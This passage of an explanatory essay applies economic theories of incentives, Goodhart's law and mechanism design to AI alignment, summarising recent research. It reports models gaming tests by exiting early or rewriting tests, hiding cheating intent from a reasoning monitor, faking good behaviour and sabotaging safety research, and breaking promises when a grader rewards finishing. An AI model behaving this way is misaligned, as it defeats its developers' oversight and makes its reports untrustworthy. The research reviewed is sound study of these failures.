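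Other researchers reject the idea that an AI is a self-interested agent. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) treats the AI as an executor of instructions, with no preferences and no choice about effort. The self-interested agent is the wealth manager who uses it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that incentive pay "has no purchase" on an AI agent, but it keeps the theory's account of how much freedom to give an agent. More freedom saves the principal time on supervision but increases the losses from the agent's mistakes, so she has to balance the two.

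The rent may also go to a company. A user who pays for an answer often can't tell whether the provider used its best model or a cheap one. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) finds that affordable inspection can eliminate this moral hazard. But the provider may then earn a higher rent, because some expensive models are worth paying for only if the user can inspect.

The agent may also be wrong about the world. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin et al., 2026) simulated a principal who knows how likely each outcome is and an agent with mistaken beliefs. The principal promised this agent more than she would have promised one who shared her beliefs, but on average she paid less and ended up better off. She can promise a large sum for an outcome that the agent wrongly thinks likely, so the agent earns less than it expects.

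But the principal needs to know what the agent believes, and Yılmaz and colleagues found that even small errors about this could cause large losses. In the worked example, an agent that overestimated its chance of success from hard work at 0.9 would need a bonus of only 2. If the principal offers 2 but the agent correctly estimates the chance at 0.8, the agent doesn't work hard, and the chance of success drops by half. We can learn little from these simulations about Christiano's fear, because they assume that the principal understands the world better than the agent does, whereas a very capable AI could understand it better than the principal.

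*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), written at the Bank for International Settlements, estimates the total loss, though with much guesswork. In its model, AI agents pursue both their firm's profit and a score that is worthless to the owner, such as a test result obtained without doing the work. They divert some computing capacity to raising the score. As useful AI work becomes scarcer, firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful AI work brings in more profit. That gives the agents a reason to divert less.

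Diversion also raises the chance of a disaster that hits every firm. The disaster would destroy part of the firms' income but leave the agents' scores intact, so agents gain less from honest work as the disaster becomes more likely. For some parameter values, the economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. In those cases, Hanson's assumption that losses grow in proportion to activity would fail, even though the agents are no smarter than their owners.

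To gauge the possible losses, Pinter asked language models for plausible parameter values. Their twelve central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity and that the disaster has a probability of 0.1% to 1.3%. The disaster would destroy 10–20% of output, so the expected loss from it is below 0.25% of output. However, the low diversion in those answers was mostly an assumption, and in two of the 36 scenarios the models also supplied, the probability of disaster was about 68% and 83%. Pinter suggests that economists next measure how much capacity real AI agents divert and how this changes with prices and the rewards firms set.

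## Why do measures stop working once AI systems are trained on them?

The score in Pinter's model is worthless to the firm's owner from the start, but most measures are useful at first and get worse once people rely on them. The economist Charles Goodhart described this pattern in 1975, after it had upset the Bank of England's plans for controlling the money supply.

### What went wrong at the Bank of England

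In 1970 Goodhart and Andrew Crockett, both then at the Bank of England, found that the amount of money held in Britain had a stable relationship with incomes, prices and interest rates. This was true of both narrow money (M1, mostly cash and current accounts) and broad money (M3, which also includes deposits that earn interest). The finding helped the Bank's case for abolishing its caps on bank lending, because if the relationship was stable, the Bank could restrain the money supply by raising interest rates instead. It lifted the caps in 1971.

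Broad money then grew much faster than the relationship implied. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, fitted equations to data from 1963 to 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. The equation for M3 predicted too little growth in nine of them, and in eight the error was more than twice its standard error. The equation for M1 had errors that large in only two quarters.

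The 1971 reform had also ended the big banks' agreement on interest rates. The banks began to bid against each other for large deposits, so companies kept more money in the bank. In a memoir, *Whither Now?*, Goodhart recalls that deposit rates rose so high relative to lending rates that some borrowers took out loans just to deposit the money.

Similar relationships broke down in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974. Goodhart noticed that the worst breakdown was almost always in the measure the central bank had chosen as its guide. In a footnote to a Sydney conference paper, reprinted in Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*, he joked that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities try to use it "for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry in his own words, calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation, with no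 deeper analysis. The British case is also an odd model for reward hacking, because nobody was trying to make M3 look good. The banks wanted market share, and the reform had changed the conditions under which the old relationship held.

The American economist Robert Lucas made a related criticism in 1976, based on the theory that people choose what to do partly in response to government policy. A relationship estimated under one policy may therefore not hold under another. For example, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, but if a government raises inflation to create jobs, people may come to expect the inflation and the jobs may not appear. Goodhart regards his law as more general, because it also covers officials who set a target and then overlook manipulation so that they can claim success.

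The psychologist Donald Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it and distort whatever it was meant to monitor. In one experiment in Texarkana, a school programme paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) remark in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that Campbell arguably stated the idea before Goodhart.

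The best-known wording came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audits of British universities, *'Improving ratings'*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." AI researchers often quote this sentence as Goodhart's law, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) do in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. It is easier to remember than Goodhart's version, but it doesn't explain why the measure fails.

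### Four ways to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four reasons why measures stop working. The *regressional* variant comes from ordinary error. If a developer generates a hundred answers and keeps the one that a reward model rates highest, that rating is probably high partly because of an error in the answer's favour. The answer will usually be good, but less good than its rating. The *extremal* variant arises when a relationship that holds for ordinary cases fails for unusual ones. Raters may prefer a 300-word answer to a 50-word one because it covers more, and a model trained on their preferences may then produce 3,000 words of padding.

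In the *causal* variant, the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. Experts often sound confident because they know the subject, but training a model to sound confident won't teach it the subject. The *adversarial* variant requires a second party with its own aims. If customers choose between AI models by their scores on a public test, a company can train its model on the test questions, much as the contractors did in Texarkana.

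These failures need different remedies. Averaging several ratings reduces ordinary error, and collecting ratings of very long answers helps reduce padding. Neither will stop a company that has seen the test from tailoring its system to it.

### When a salary is better than a bonus

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why paying people according to a good measure can do harm even if nobody cheats. In their model, an agent divides time and attention among several tasks, and the principal can measure some of them better than others. A bonus for one task then draws effort away from the rest. Their examples included teachers, who might neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depended on test scores.

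Suppose the café manager serves customers and trains new staff. The owner can see the takings but can't tell how well he trains people. On a flat wage he is content to work 40 hours a week, and he divides them evenly between the two tasks because she asks him to. For each task, the first 20 hours are worth €50 an hour to her and any further hours are worth €10, so his work is worth €2,000 a week. If she offers a bonus based on takings, he might work 50 hours and spend all of them serving customers. That is worth 20 × 50 + 30 × 10 = €1,300, so she loses €700 a week before paying the bonus.

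The flat wage is better only because this manager does useful work without a bonus. If he did nothing on a flat wage, the owner would be better off paying the bonus and keeping the rest of the €1,300. Holmström and Milgrom therefore looked for other remedies, such as giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another.

A developer can do the equivalent of paying a salary by leaving a measure out of training and relying on what the AI system already does. As with the manager, this works only if that behavior is useful.

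### Wang and Huang's theorem

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapted the multitask model to AI and concluded that reward hacking is a permanent feature of trained systems, whichever training method developers use. They start from five assumptions, which they call axioms:

- The quality of the system's work has several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
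- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The system responds to the evaluation.
- The system has limited resources, such as computing power.
- Each extra tool adds something to evaluate, and so do some pairs of tools used together.

The main result needs only the first four. It treats the system as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities of its work. If the developer's true weight on a quality is w, and the evaluation rewards that quality with weight r, the system acts on these weights:

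- measured quality: λr + (1 − λ)w
- unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)w

The *alignment gap*, λ, is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how far the system's behaviour is driven by the evaluation rather than by goals absorbed from its developer. Wang and Huang propose estimating it by comparing the system's behaviour with and without evaluation. They prove that the system always puts too little effort into what nobody measures.

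Suppose a developer values accuracy and clarity equally, with a weight of 1 each. The system has one unit of effort to divide between them, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation measures only clarity and rewards it with a weight of 2, and λ is 0.5.

- weight on clarity: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5
- weight on accuracy: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

With square roots, the system does best by dividing its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, 2.25 to 0.25, so clarity gets 0.9 of the effort and accuracy gets 0.1. The developer receives √0.9 + √0.1 ≈ 1.26, about 11% less than the √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41 that an even split would have given.

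The *distortion index* for a quality is the system's weight on it divided by the developer's true weight. In this example, the index is 1.5 for clarity and 0.5 for accuracy. Developers can often calculate how strongly a reward model responds to each quality, and can ask experts for the true weights, so they could predict before release where a system will go wrong. For example, if the reward model puts more weight on pleasing the user than the developer does, the index predicts flattery.

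To tell which qualities get too much effort, a developer has to compare their indices with each other. Wang and Huang state that if all qualities respond to effort in the same way, any quality with an index above 1 gets too much, but this is wrong. Suppose three equally valued qualities have indices of 3, 1.5 and 0.5. In the square-root example, the quality with an index of 1.5 gets 2.25 ÷ (9 + 2.25 + 0.25), or about 20% of the effort, although it should get a third.

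Wang and Huang infer from the fifth assumption that reward hacking in AI agents gets worse without limit as their tools multiply, unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools. If every tool and every pair of tools needs its own check, ten tools need 55 checks (10 for the tools and 45 for the pairs) and a hundred need 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool would complete 91% of the checks needed for ten tools but only 10% for a hundred. Wang and Huang suggest testing the prediction by giving one model more and more tools and measuring the qualities that nobody rewards.

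### How large is the loss?

The theorem shows that some effort will go to the wrong place, but not how much value the developer loses. Because the system's total effort is fixed, a reward can only move effort around. If the developer in the example stopped rewarding clarity, both weights would be 0.5 and the system would divide its effort perfectly. In practice, this would be poor advice because developers use rewards largely to get useful work out of a model in the first place. Extra effort can also make up for a bad split. With 1.25 units of effort, the distorted system in the example is worth as much to the developer as a perfect system with one unit.

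The model also assumes that work on one quality doesn't improve another. Careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and clearer, and Wang and Huang accept that such overlaps reduce the distortion. But some qualities are worthless without each other, such as a program's speed and its correctness. If the developer's value were the product of the two qualities, the split of 0.9 to 0.1 would lose 40% of that value rather than 11%.

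For the claim about tools, Wang and Huang show that the share of qualities covered by the evaluation falls towards zero, but they assume that the loss rises as coverage falls. The square-root example, extended to many equally valued qualities, shows that narrow measures are dangerous when combined with strong rewards, but not necessarily on their own. If the reward on each measured quality stays at 2, the loss peaks at about 13% when the evaluation covers a quarter of the qualities, and it drops to 2% at 1% coverage, because the few measured qualities then draw little effort away from the many others. If the developer instead keeps the total reward constant and concentrates it on fewer qualities, the loss is about 45% at 10% coverage and 80% at 1%.

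A developer might also use one overall score that depends on everything. Wang and Huang reply that a single number covers only one dimension, but this reply is weak because the reward in their own model is already a single total to which every measured quality contributes. A café's profit is also one number, and it reflects the service, the coffee and the rent. An overall score that gave every quality its true weight would cause no distortion, but nobody knows how to build one for most of the work people want from AI.

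Wang and Huang also conjecture, without proof, that a sufficiently capable system would start to make its work harder to evaluate. They call this the Campbell regime. Better evaluation might then achieve little, and a more capable system could be worse for its developer.

### What happens as training continues

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this kind of loss in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to reproduce its scores, then optimised a language model against them. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold model's score rose for a while and then fell.

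They described the curves with simple formulas. Let d be the distance between the optimised model and the original (the square root of a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ), and a and b be constants fitted to the data.

- choosing the best of many answers: gold score = d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

If a is 1 and b is 0.1, for instance, the first curve peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to zero when d is 10. Larger imitations, and imitations trained on more data, allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. Penalising drift from the original model gave no better gold score at a given distance than stopping early. The experiment used small models by today's standards, and the gold judge was a program, so the formulas may not describe how people would rate current systems.

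Developers have since made more use of rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. According to Wang, Tian and colleagues, this doesn't remove the problem, because a checker that looks only at the answer gives the same score to a correct answer with sound reasoning and a lucky guess with invented reasoning. They argue that every kind of reward reduces many human aims to a small signal, and that training leads systems to exploit whatever the signal leaves out. In their classification, the mildest cases exploit surface features such as length and flattery. More capable systems fake their reasoning or exploit the habits of a particular judge, and systems with access to tools may rewrite the tests.

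Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied one such case in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). A model in training on coding tasks learned tricks such as quitting the program before the tests could fail. A second model, used as a monitor, caught more of this cheating when it could read the first model's written reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers also penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating. The model was now being trained to satisfy the monitor as well as the tests, which resembles Wang and Huang's Campbell regime.

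Cheating can also spread beyond the task where a model learned it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that after a model learned to cheat on coding tasks, it also began to fake good behaviour and sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented much of the spread, even though the model continued to cheat. A bad measure may therefore cause harm beyond the task it was meant to measure, which economists' multitask model leaves out.

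### Better proxies

In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a way to reason about imperfect rewards, which Liu, Sun and Zheng developed further in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). The developer starts with a *reference policy*, an existing way of behaving that is safe enough. In the situations that arise under this policy, the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation of r, but they may disagree completely elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a system that does worse on the true reward than the reference policy.

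Laidlaw and colleagues penalised a system for moving away from the situations that the reference policy meets. Liu and colleagues instead considered every true reward that fits the known correlation, and trained the system to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They proved a minimum for how much the system improves on the reference policy. Write G for its gain on the proxy and M for how far its behaviour has moved, with rewards in standard deviations:

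- true improvement ≥ rG − √(1 − r²) × √(M − G²)

With r = 0.8, G = 1 and M = 2, the true reward must rise by at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If M is 5 instead, the lower bound is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the true reward might fall. As in the 2022 experiment, a system can safely gain from an imperfect measure up to a point, which comes sooner when the measure is worse.

In tests across five environments, the new method beat the older one on worst-case reward, as expected, since it is designed to maximise that. More impressively, its average reward was also higher and varied less over a wide range of correlations. But the developer has to choose a value for r without seeing the true reward, and the guarantee covers only situations that sometimes arise under the reference policy. It therefore doesn't apply when an AI does something that nobody has done before, which is one reason people want advanced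 AI.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more pessimistic about very capable systems, although they note that most reported reward hacking has been harmless and that developers could usually fix the objective. Under their conditions, almost any fixed objective based only on outcomes leads a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over harmlessly, but a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary score could rearrange the world to raise that score. To specify a safe objective, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about human preferences.

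This differs from the square-root example, where extra effort made up for the distortion, because the two models allow for different kinds of harm. In Wang and Huang's model, the worst a system can do to an unmeasured quality is neglect it, which leaves it at zero. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the system can destroy things people already have. One of their examples is a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and good results in simulated tests. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any software change accepted, so the grid would keep running as before. A very competent one could find extreme ways to raise its score.

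They also prove that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and gives valuable results, much like stopping at the top of the 2022 curves. Their theorem assumes that the objective never changes, but developers revise objectives when they notice a problem. Revision helps while mistakes are small and visible, but it helps less if the system has learned to hide them or if the first serious mistake can't be undone.

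## Do AI systems respond to incentives as economic theory assumes?

The café owner's bonus works because the manager compares what he would earn by working hard with what he would earn by coasting. Wang and Huang's theorem assumes that AI systems make a similar comparison. Researchers can often work out on paper whether a training setup rewards some behaviour, but only experiments can show whether the trained system then pursues that reward. Several experiments in 2026 tested this on leading models.

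### Reading incentives off a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse training setups with *causal influence diagrams*. These are drawings in which arrows run from causes to effects, with special marks for the system's decision and for the quantity it is trained to maximise. One of their examples is a program that picks posts for a social media user and earns its reward from clicks. The diagram has these arrows:

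- the user's original opinions → the program's model of the user → the posts it shows
- the posts → the user's later opinions → clicks
- the original opinions → the later opinions
- the posts → clicks

A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal way of making the decision takes that variable into account. The user's original opinions can have one, because the best choice of posts depends on what the user is like, and the designers want the system to take those opinions into account.

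An *instrumental control incentive* exists when the system can affect its reward through a variable. One test is to suppose that the program could choose how its posts affect the user's later opinions, separately from everything else the posts do. If that choice would change the expected number of clicks, the program has an incentive to control those opinions. For example, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the program could gain by showing posts that make people angry.

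Everitt and colleagues proved that the diagram's arrows alone show where each incentive is possible. A control incentive requires a path from the decision through the variable to the reward. A response incentive requires a path from the variable to the decision, after deleting any link that carries no useful information. To remove the incentive to change the user's opinions, the designers can reward the program for the clicks that a separate model of the original user predicts. The user's later opinions then have no path to the reward, so the program gains nothing by changing them. This fails if the separate model learns from clicks that earlier posts have already influenced.

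The diagrams cannot show how strong an incentive is, and the designer has to know the causal links before drawing a diagram. A program could also make users angry as a side effect, with no incentive to do so. Most importantly, the theorems are about the best possible policy, but a real program may never have learned that making users angry helps it achieve its objective.

### Paying to help a teammate

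In 1982 Holmström described how people who share the results of their work can put in too little effort. Suppose two partners split a café's profit equally. Either partner would want at least €15 for doing an evening's cleaning, which raises the profit by €20. Together they would gain €5 from the cleaning, but the one who cleans gets only €10, so neither of them does it.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) models the problem as a game between two AI agents. Each agent picks from a list of options with visible values. One option on each list is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. To do so, that agent has to pay a query cost and give up a small task of its own worth 0.35. It can then post an anonymous warning.

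In one version, Malenfant scripted the partner so that the team always succeeded if the tested agent queried and always failed if it didn't. The team's success was worth 1 in total, and the agent received a share of that. Leaving out a small reward that it got either way, its payoffs were:

- if it queries: its share − the query cost
- if it does its own task: 0.35

An agent that maximises its own score should therefore query only when its share is above 0.35 plus the query cost. If a query costs 0.10, the threshold is 0.45. An agent with a share of 0.40 would get 0.30 by querying and 0.35 by declining, although a query would bring the team a payoff of 1 at a total cost of 0.45.

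Malenfant gave each model 3,015 decisions at nine query costs and looked for the share at which it started to query more than half the time. That share differed from the predicted boundary by an average of 0.013 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Nemotron queried in none of 405 decisions when querying would have left it 0.05 worse off, and in 404 of 405 when querying would have left it 0.05 better off.

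Anthropic's Fable 5, by contrast, queried in 97.9% of the decisions where querying lowered its payoff, and hardly reacted to its share or to the cost of querying. It always correctly identified which action had the higher payoff, so it had not misunderstood the game. Opus also queried in 46.3% of the decisions where it lost by doing so, and both models sometimes wrote that they accepted the loss to keep the other agent from an unsafe choice. But Opus queried in only 14.8% of the decisions where it would lose just 0.05, so it must have queried more often when the loss was larger, which is the opposite of what a self-interested agent would do. Opus's small average error shows that it switched near the predicted boundary, but is weak evidence of how it chose further away.

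Fable looks generous in this version but not in the full game, where its partner was another AI agent. In that game, it queried 55.6% of the time when queries were free, 5.6% at a cost of 0.15 and never at 0.40. Both agents would have done better by querying at any cost below 0.30, and Sol queried 98.9% of the time at a cost of 0.15. Fable's teams never succeeded, whatever the query cost. Fable may have been less willing to pay for a query when its partner might ignore the warning, but Malenfant's results don't establish this.

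Malenfant also let models rewrite their own instructions after reviewing their scores. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 raised its teams' success rate from 22.2% to 100%, while its use of queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. It had learned that the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one, so it could avoid that option without making a query. When Malenfant reversed the pattern, success fell to zero. The score rewarded safe choices regardless of how the agents made them, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

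### Points that buy nothing

The models in these games could not spend their points. A model that tracks the boundary may simply be following an instruction to maximise a number, as it would solve any other arithmetic problem.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) compared describing incentives to AI agents in the prompt with giving them real resources. In 240 runs with two models on 60 tasks, the descriptions had no detectable effect on success. A policy that gave the agents more resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Su argues that resources can serve as payment if they depend on an agent's record and the agent can use them, but does not claim that the agents have needs or feelings.

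The second result is weak evidence of motivation, because more computing power makes a model more capable whether or not it is motivated. A better coffee machine would raise the café's revenue even if the manager were idle. The first result is compatible with Malenfant's if models treat stated payoffs as part of the task but do not hold back effort that a bonus could draw out. In that case, models would differ from the manager, whose bonus pays for work he would otherwise avoid.

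### Do models learn to seek reward?

Rewards change a model during training. The trained model might aim to do the task well, or it might aim for whatever is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Researchers call the second disposition *reward-seeking*. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking. The program that circled the targets in a boat race was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of a reward and so wasn't seeking one. A model can also seek reward without hacking it, for example when it decides not to rig a test because a grader would probably notice.

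A reward-seeking model can behave like an honest one, so observing its behavior is not enough to tell them apart. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

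The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if they believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if they believed it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it thought would score well than the early version's did.

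Højmark and colleagues tested which of several authorities models sided with when the authorities' preferences conflicted on trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while their choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law changed much less. Better absorption of the documents by later versions would not alone explain this difference. The method also measured a larger shift towards the grader's preference in models that other researchers had trained to cheat. With that training, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

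The increase in o3 was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, which has public versions from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and did not find the effect. So this kind of training doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking, and it would be useful to know what in o3's training produced it.

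### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a toy mathematical model, that reinforcement learning on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model has a separate habit for each kind of task, and each habit starts with 100 times the weight of reward-seeking. Each round of training adds 1% to the weight of every strategy that works on its task. If all 1,000 rounds use one kind of task, the habit for that task and reward-seeking grow equally, so the habit stays 100 times as heavy. If the rounds are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each habit grows in only 100 of them, by a factor of about 2.7. Reward-seeking grows in all 1,000, by a factor of about 21,000, and ends up about 77 times as heavy as any habit.

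The calculation assumes that reward-seeking works as well as a specialised habit, and that strengthening it on one task strengthens it on all others. If models learn a separate version of it for each kind of task, the advantage disappears. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety could make reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at the start, and each tenfold drop in its starting probability required roughly the same proportional increase in variety.

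Most arguments about which traits training favours are still qualitative. To make them easier to test, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij wrote the paper with colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

Traits can also spread without helping at all. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

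- change in a trait's average = (covariance of success and the trait ÷ average success) + change in the trait as it is passed on

Suppose half of a model's answers begin by restating the question. Those answers are right 60% of the time and the others 40%, perhaps because careful answers are more likely both to restate the question and to be right. If training makes each answer more common in proportion to its success, the share that restate the question rises from 50% to 60%, even if restating it doesn't help the model answer correctly.

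The researchers tested the equation by training a model on school mathematics and rewarding only correct answers. They measured the traits in the earlier layers and froze those layers so that the equation's last term was zero. A trait's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it increased or decreased, although the size of the change varied between traits. Economists' models of contracts have no such effect, since an employee doesn't acquire a habit merely because it was correlated with a bonus.

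### What "AI preferences" means

Economists can describe people's preferences without knowing what they feel. If someone consistently chooses tea over coffee, coffee over water and tea over water, an economist can give each drink a number so that the person always picks the drink with the highest number. These numbers, called a *utility function*, summarise the choices. An AI system can have preferences in this sense without wanting anything, provided its choices are stable.

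Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for such stability in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked language models which outcome they preferred in each of many pairs, and fitted a utility function to the answers. Larger models answered more consistently and rarely chose A over B, B over C and then C over A. The fitted utilities also implied some disturbing trade-offs. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones.

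Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell re-examined this kind of evidence in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) and found that small changes in how researchers ask a question can greatly change a model's apparent values. GPT-4o's ranking of lives depended on being forced to choose, and it usually gave a neutral answer when it could. A forced choice can make a slight preference look like a firm ranking. This undermines the exchange rates more than it undermines the finding that larger models are more consistent, because random answers would often produce cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

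Answering questions is also different from acting. Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, argues that the part of a model that talks to people doesn't seem to control the part that writes code. He compares the talking part to the German ambassador to Moscow in 1941, who probably believed his own friendly assurances and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. The argument rests largely on Yudkowsky's own experience with two models, but if it is right, surveys of a model's preferences cover only the part that talks.

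Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suspects that the usual vocabulary for describing language models hinders research. Betley prefers to describe them in terms of "cognitive patterns", computations inside a model that influence its actions and that training strengthens or weakens. One model could then contain a pattern for pleasing graders and another for protecting teammates, each active in different situations, without a single utility function governing both.

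Fable's behaviour fits that description better than it fits a fixed taste for helping. Anyone who had seen it pay for its teammate in the scripted game would have wrongly predicted its behaviour in the full game. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task rather than a general trait. A principal can design a contract for an AI agent without settling whether it really wants anything, but she first needs to measure its choices in conditions close to those where the contract will apply.

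## Can rules be designed so that an AI does best by being honest?

A café manager could steal €200 from the till, but he would lose €1,000 if the owner caught him. He does better not to steal if the chance of being caught is more than 20%. In general, a person does better not to cheat when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. The economist Gary Becker built a theory of crime on this comparison in 1968, and *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied it to language models.

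In their setup, one model answers questions and can gain from a persuasive wrong answer. Another model, the auditor, decides whether to send an answer for an expensive check. Training pushes the answering model towards honesty when this margin is positive:

- audit probability × (reward for a sound answer − reward for a wrong answer that the auditor catches) − gain from cheating

Penalties for cheating are less useful than they seem, because the auditor also learns from rewards. It gains nothing by checking sound answers, so it checks less as the other model becomes more honest, which makes cheating worthwhile again. Suppose the answering model gains 2 points by cheating and loses 10 if caught. The auditor gains 9 for a catch, loses 1 for every check and loses another 1 if the answer was sound. Neither model gains by changing its behaviour when the auditor checks 20% of answers and 80% of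 answers are sound. If the developer doubles the penalty to 20, the auditor checks only 10% of answers and still only 80% are sound, so the heavier penalty reduces checking without making the model more honest. To get 90% sound answers, the developer has to raise the auditor's reward for a catch to 19.

Training may never reach this balance, so Agarwal and colleagues use another program to adjust the rewards as both models learn. With a small coding model, this reduced hallucinated answers by up to 52%.

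When systems differ, auditing enough to deter all of them may also not be worthwhile. Suppose three systems each gain 2 by cheating and lose 20, 10 and 4 respectively if caught. Deterring them takes audit rates just above 10%, 20% and 50%. The audits needed to deter the third may cost the owner more than its cheating would. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) proves that when all systems face the same audit rate, deterring all of them is best only in the limit where audits cost nothing.

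### From Hurwicz to Myerson

An audit works when it can detect cheating, but often the principal needs to learn something that only the agent knows, such as how much a job is worth to the agent. In 1960 the economist Leonid Hurwicz defined a *mechanism* as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance turns the messages into an outcome. In an auction, for example, the messages are bids. This definition let economists compare markets with any other set of rules. In 1972 Hurwicz added the idea of incentive compatibility.

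An example from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) shows why honesty is hard to get. Erika may sell her piano to Peter. Each knows only what the piano is worth to them, and any value from €0 to €1,000 is equally likely (the euros are added here). Both write down a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. Erika does better by asking for more than her true value, because she loses only sales that would have earned her almost nothing and gets a better price on the rest. Peter has the same reason to bid low. In the best outcome with simple bidding strategies, they trade only if the piano is worth at least €250 more to Peter than to Erika.

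Some other rule might do better, and the *revelation principle* narrows the search through the endless possibilities. Under this principle, any result that a mechanism can achieve can also be achieved by one in which people report what they know and do best by reporting it truthfully. Allan Gibbard formulated an early version in 1973, and Roger Myerson developed the most general one between 1979 and 1986.

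The proof starts with any mechanism for which Erika and Peter have each found their best way of playing. Each then gets an assistant that knows that strategy. Erika tells her assistant what the piano is worth to her, and it works out the price she would have written down. Peter's does the same, so the outcome is unchanged. If Erika lied to her assistant, it would play as though the piano were worth a different amount to her. She could have played that way in the original game and would have done no better, so she gains nothing by lying.

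The same worthwhile sales are lost despite the honesty, because the assistants still mark prices up and down. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism can bring about every worthwhile sale if participation is voluntary and there is no outside subsidy. They also showed that the two-price scheme does as well as any mechanism could.

A mechanism can also have several equilibria, some of them bad. In 1977, Eric Maskin showed when a designer can rule out the bad ones, but much of the theory, including most of its applications to AI, shows only that honesty is one possible equilibrium.

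### Unknown aims and unknown abilities

Erika has nothing left to do once she has reported a value, whereas an AI system that has answered a developer's questions then goes off and acts. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, adapted the theory to this case. Their AI privately knows what it wants, what it can do, what it believes and how much it will be able to find out. Events unfold in this order:

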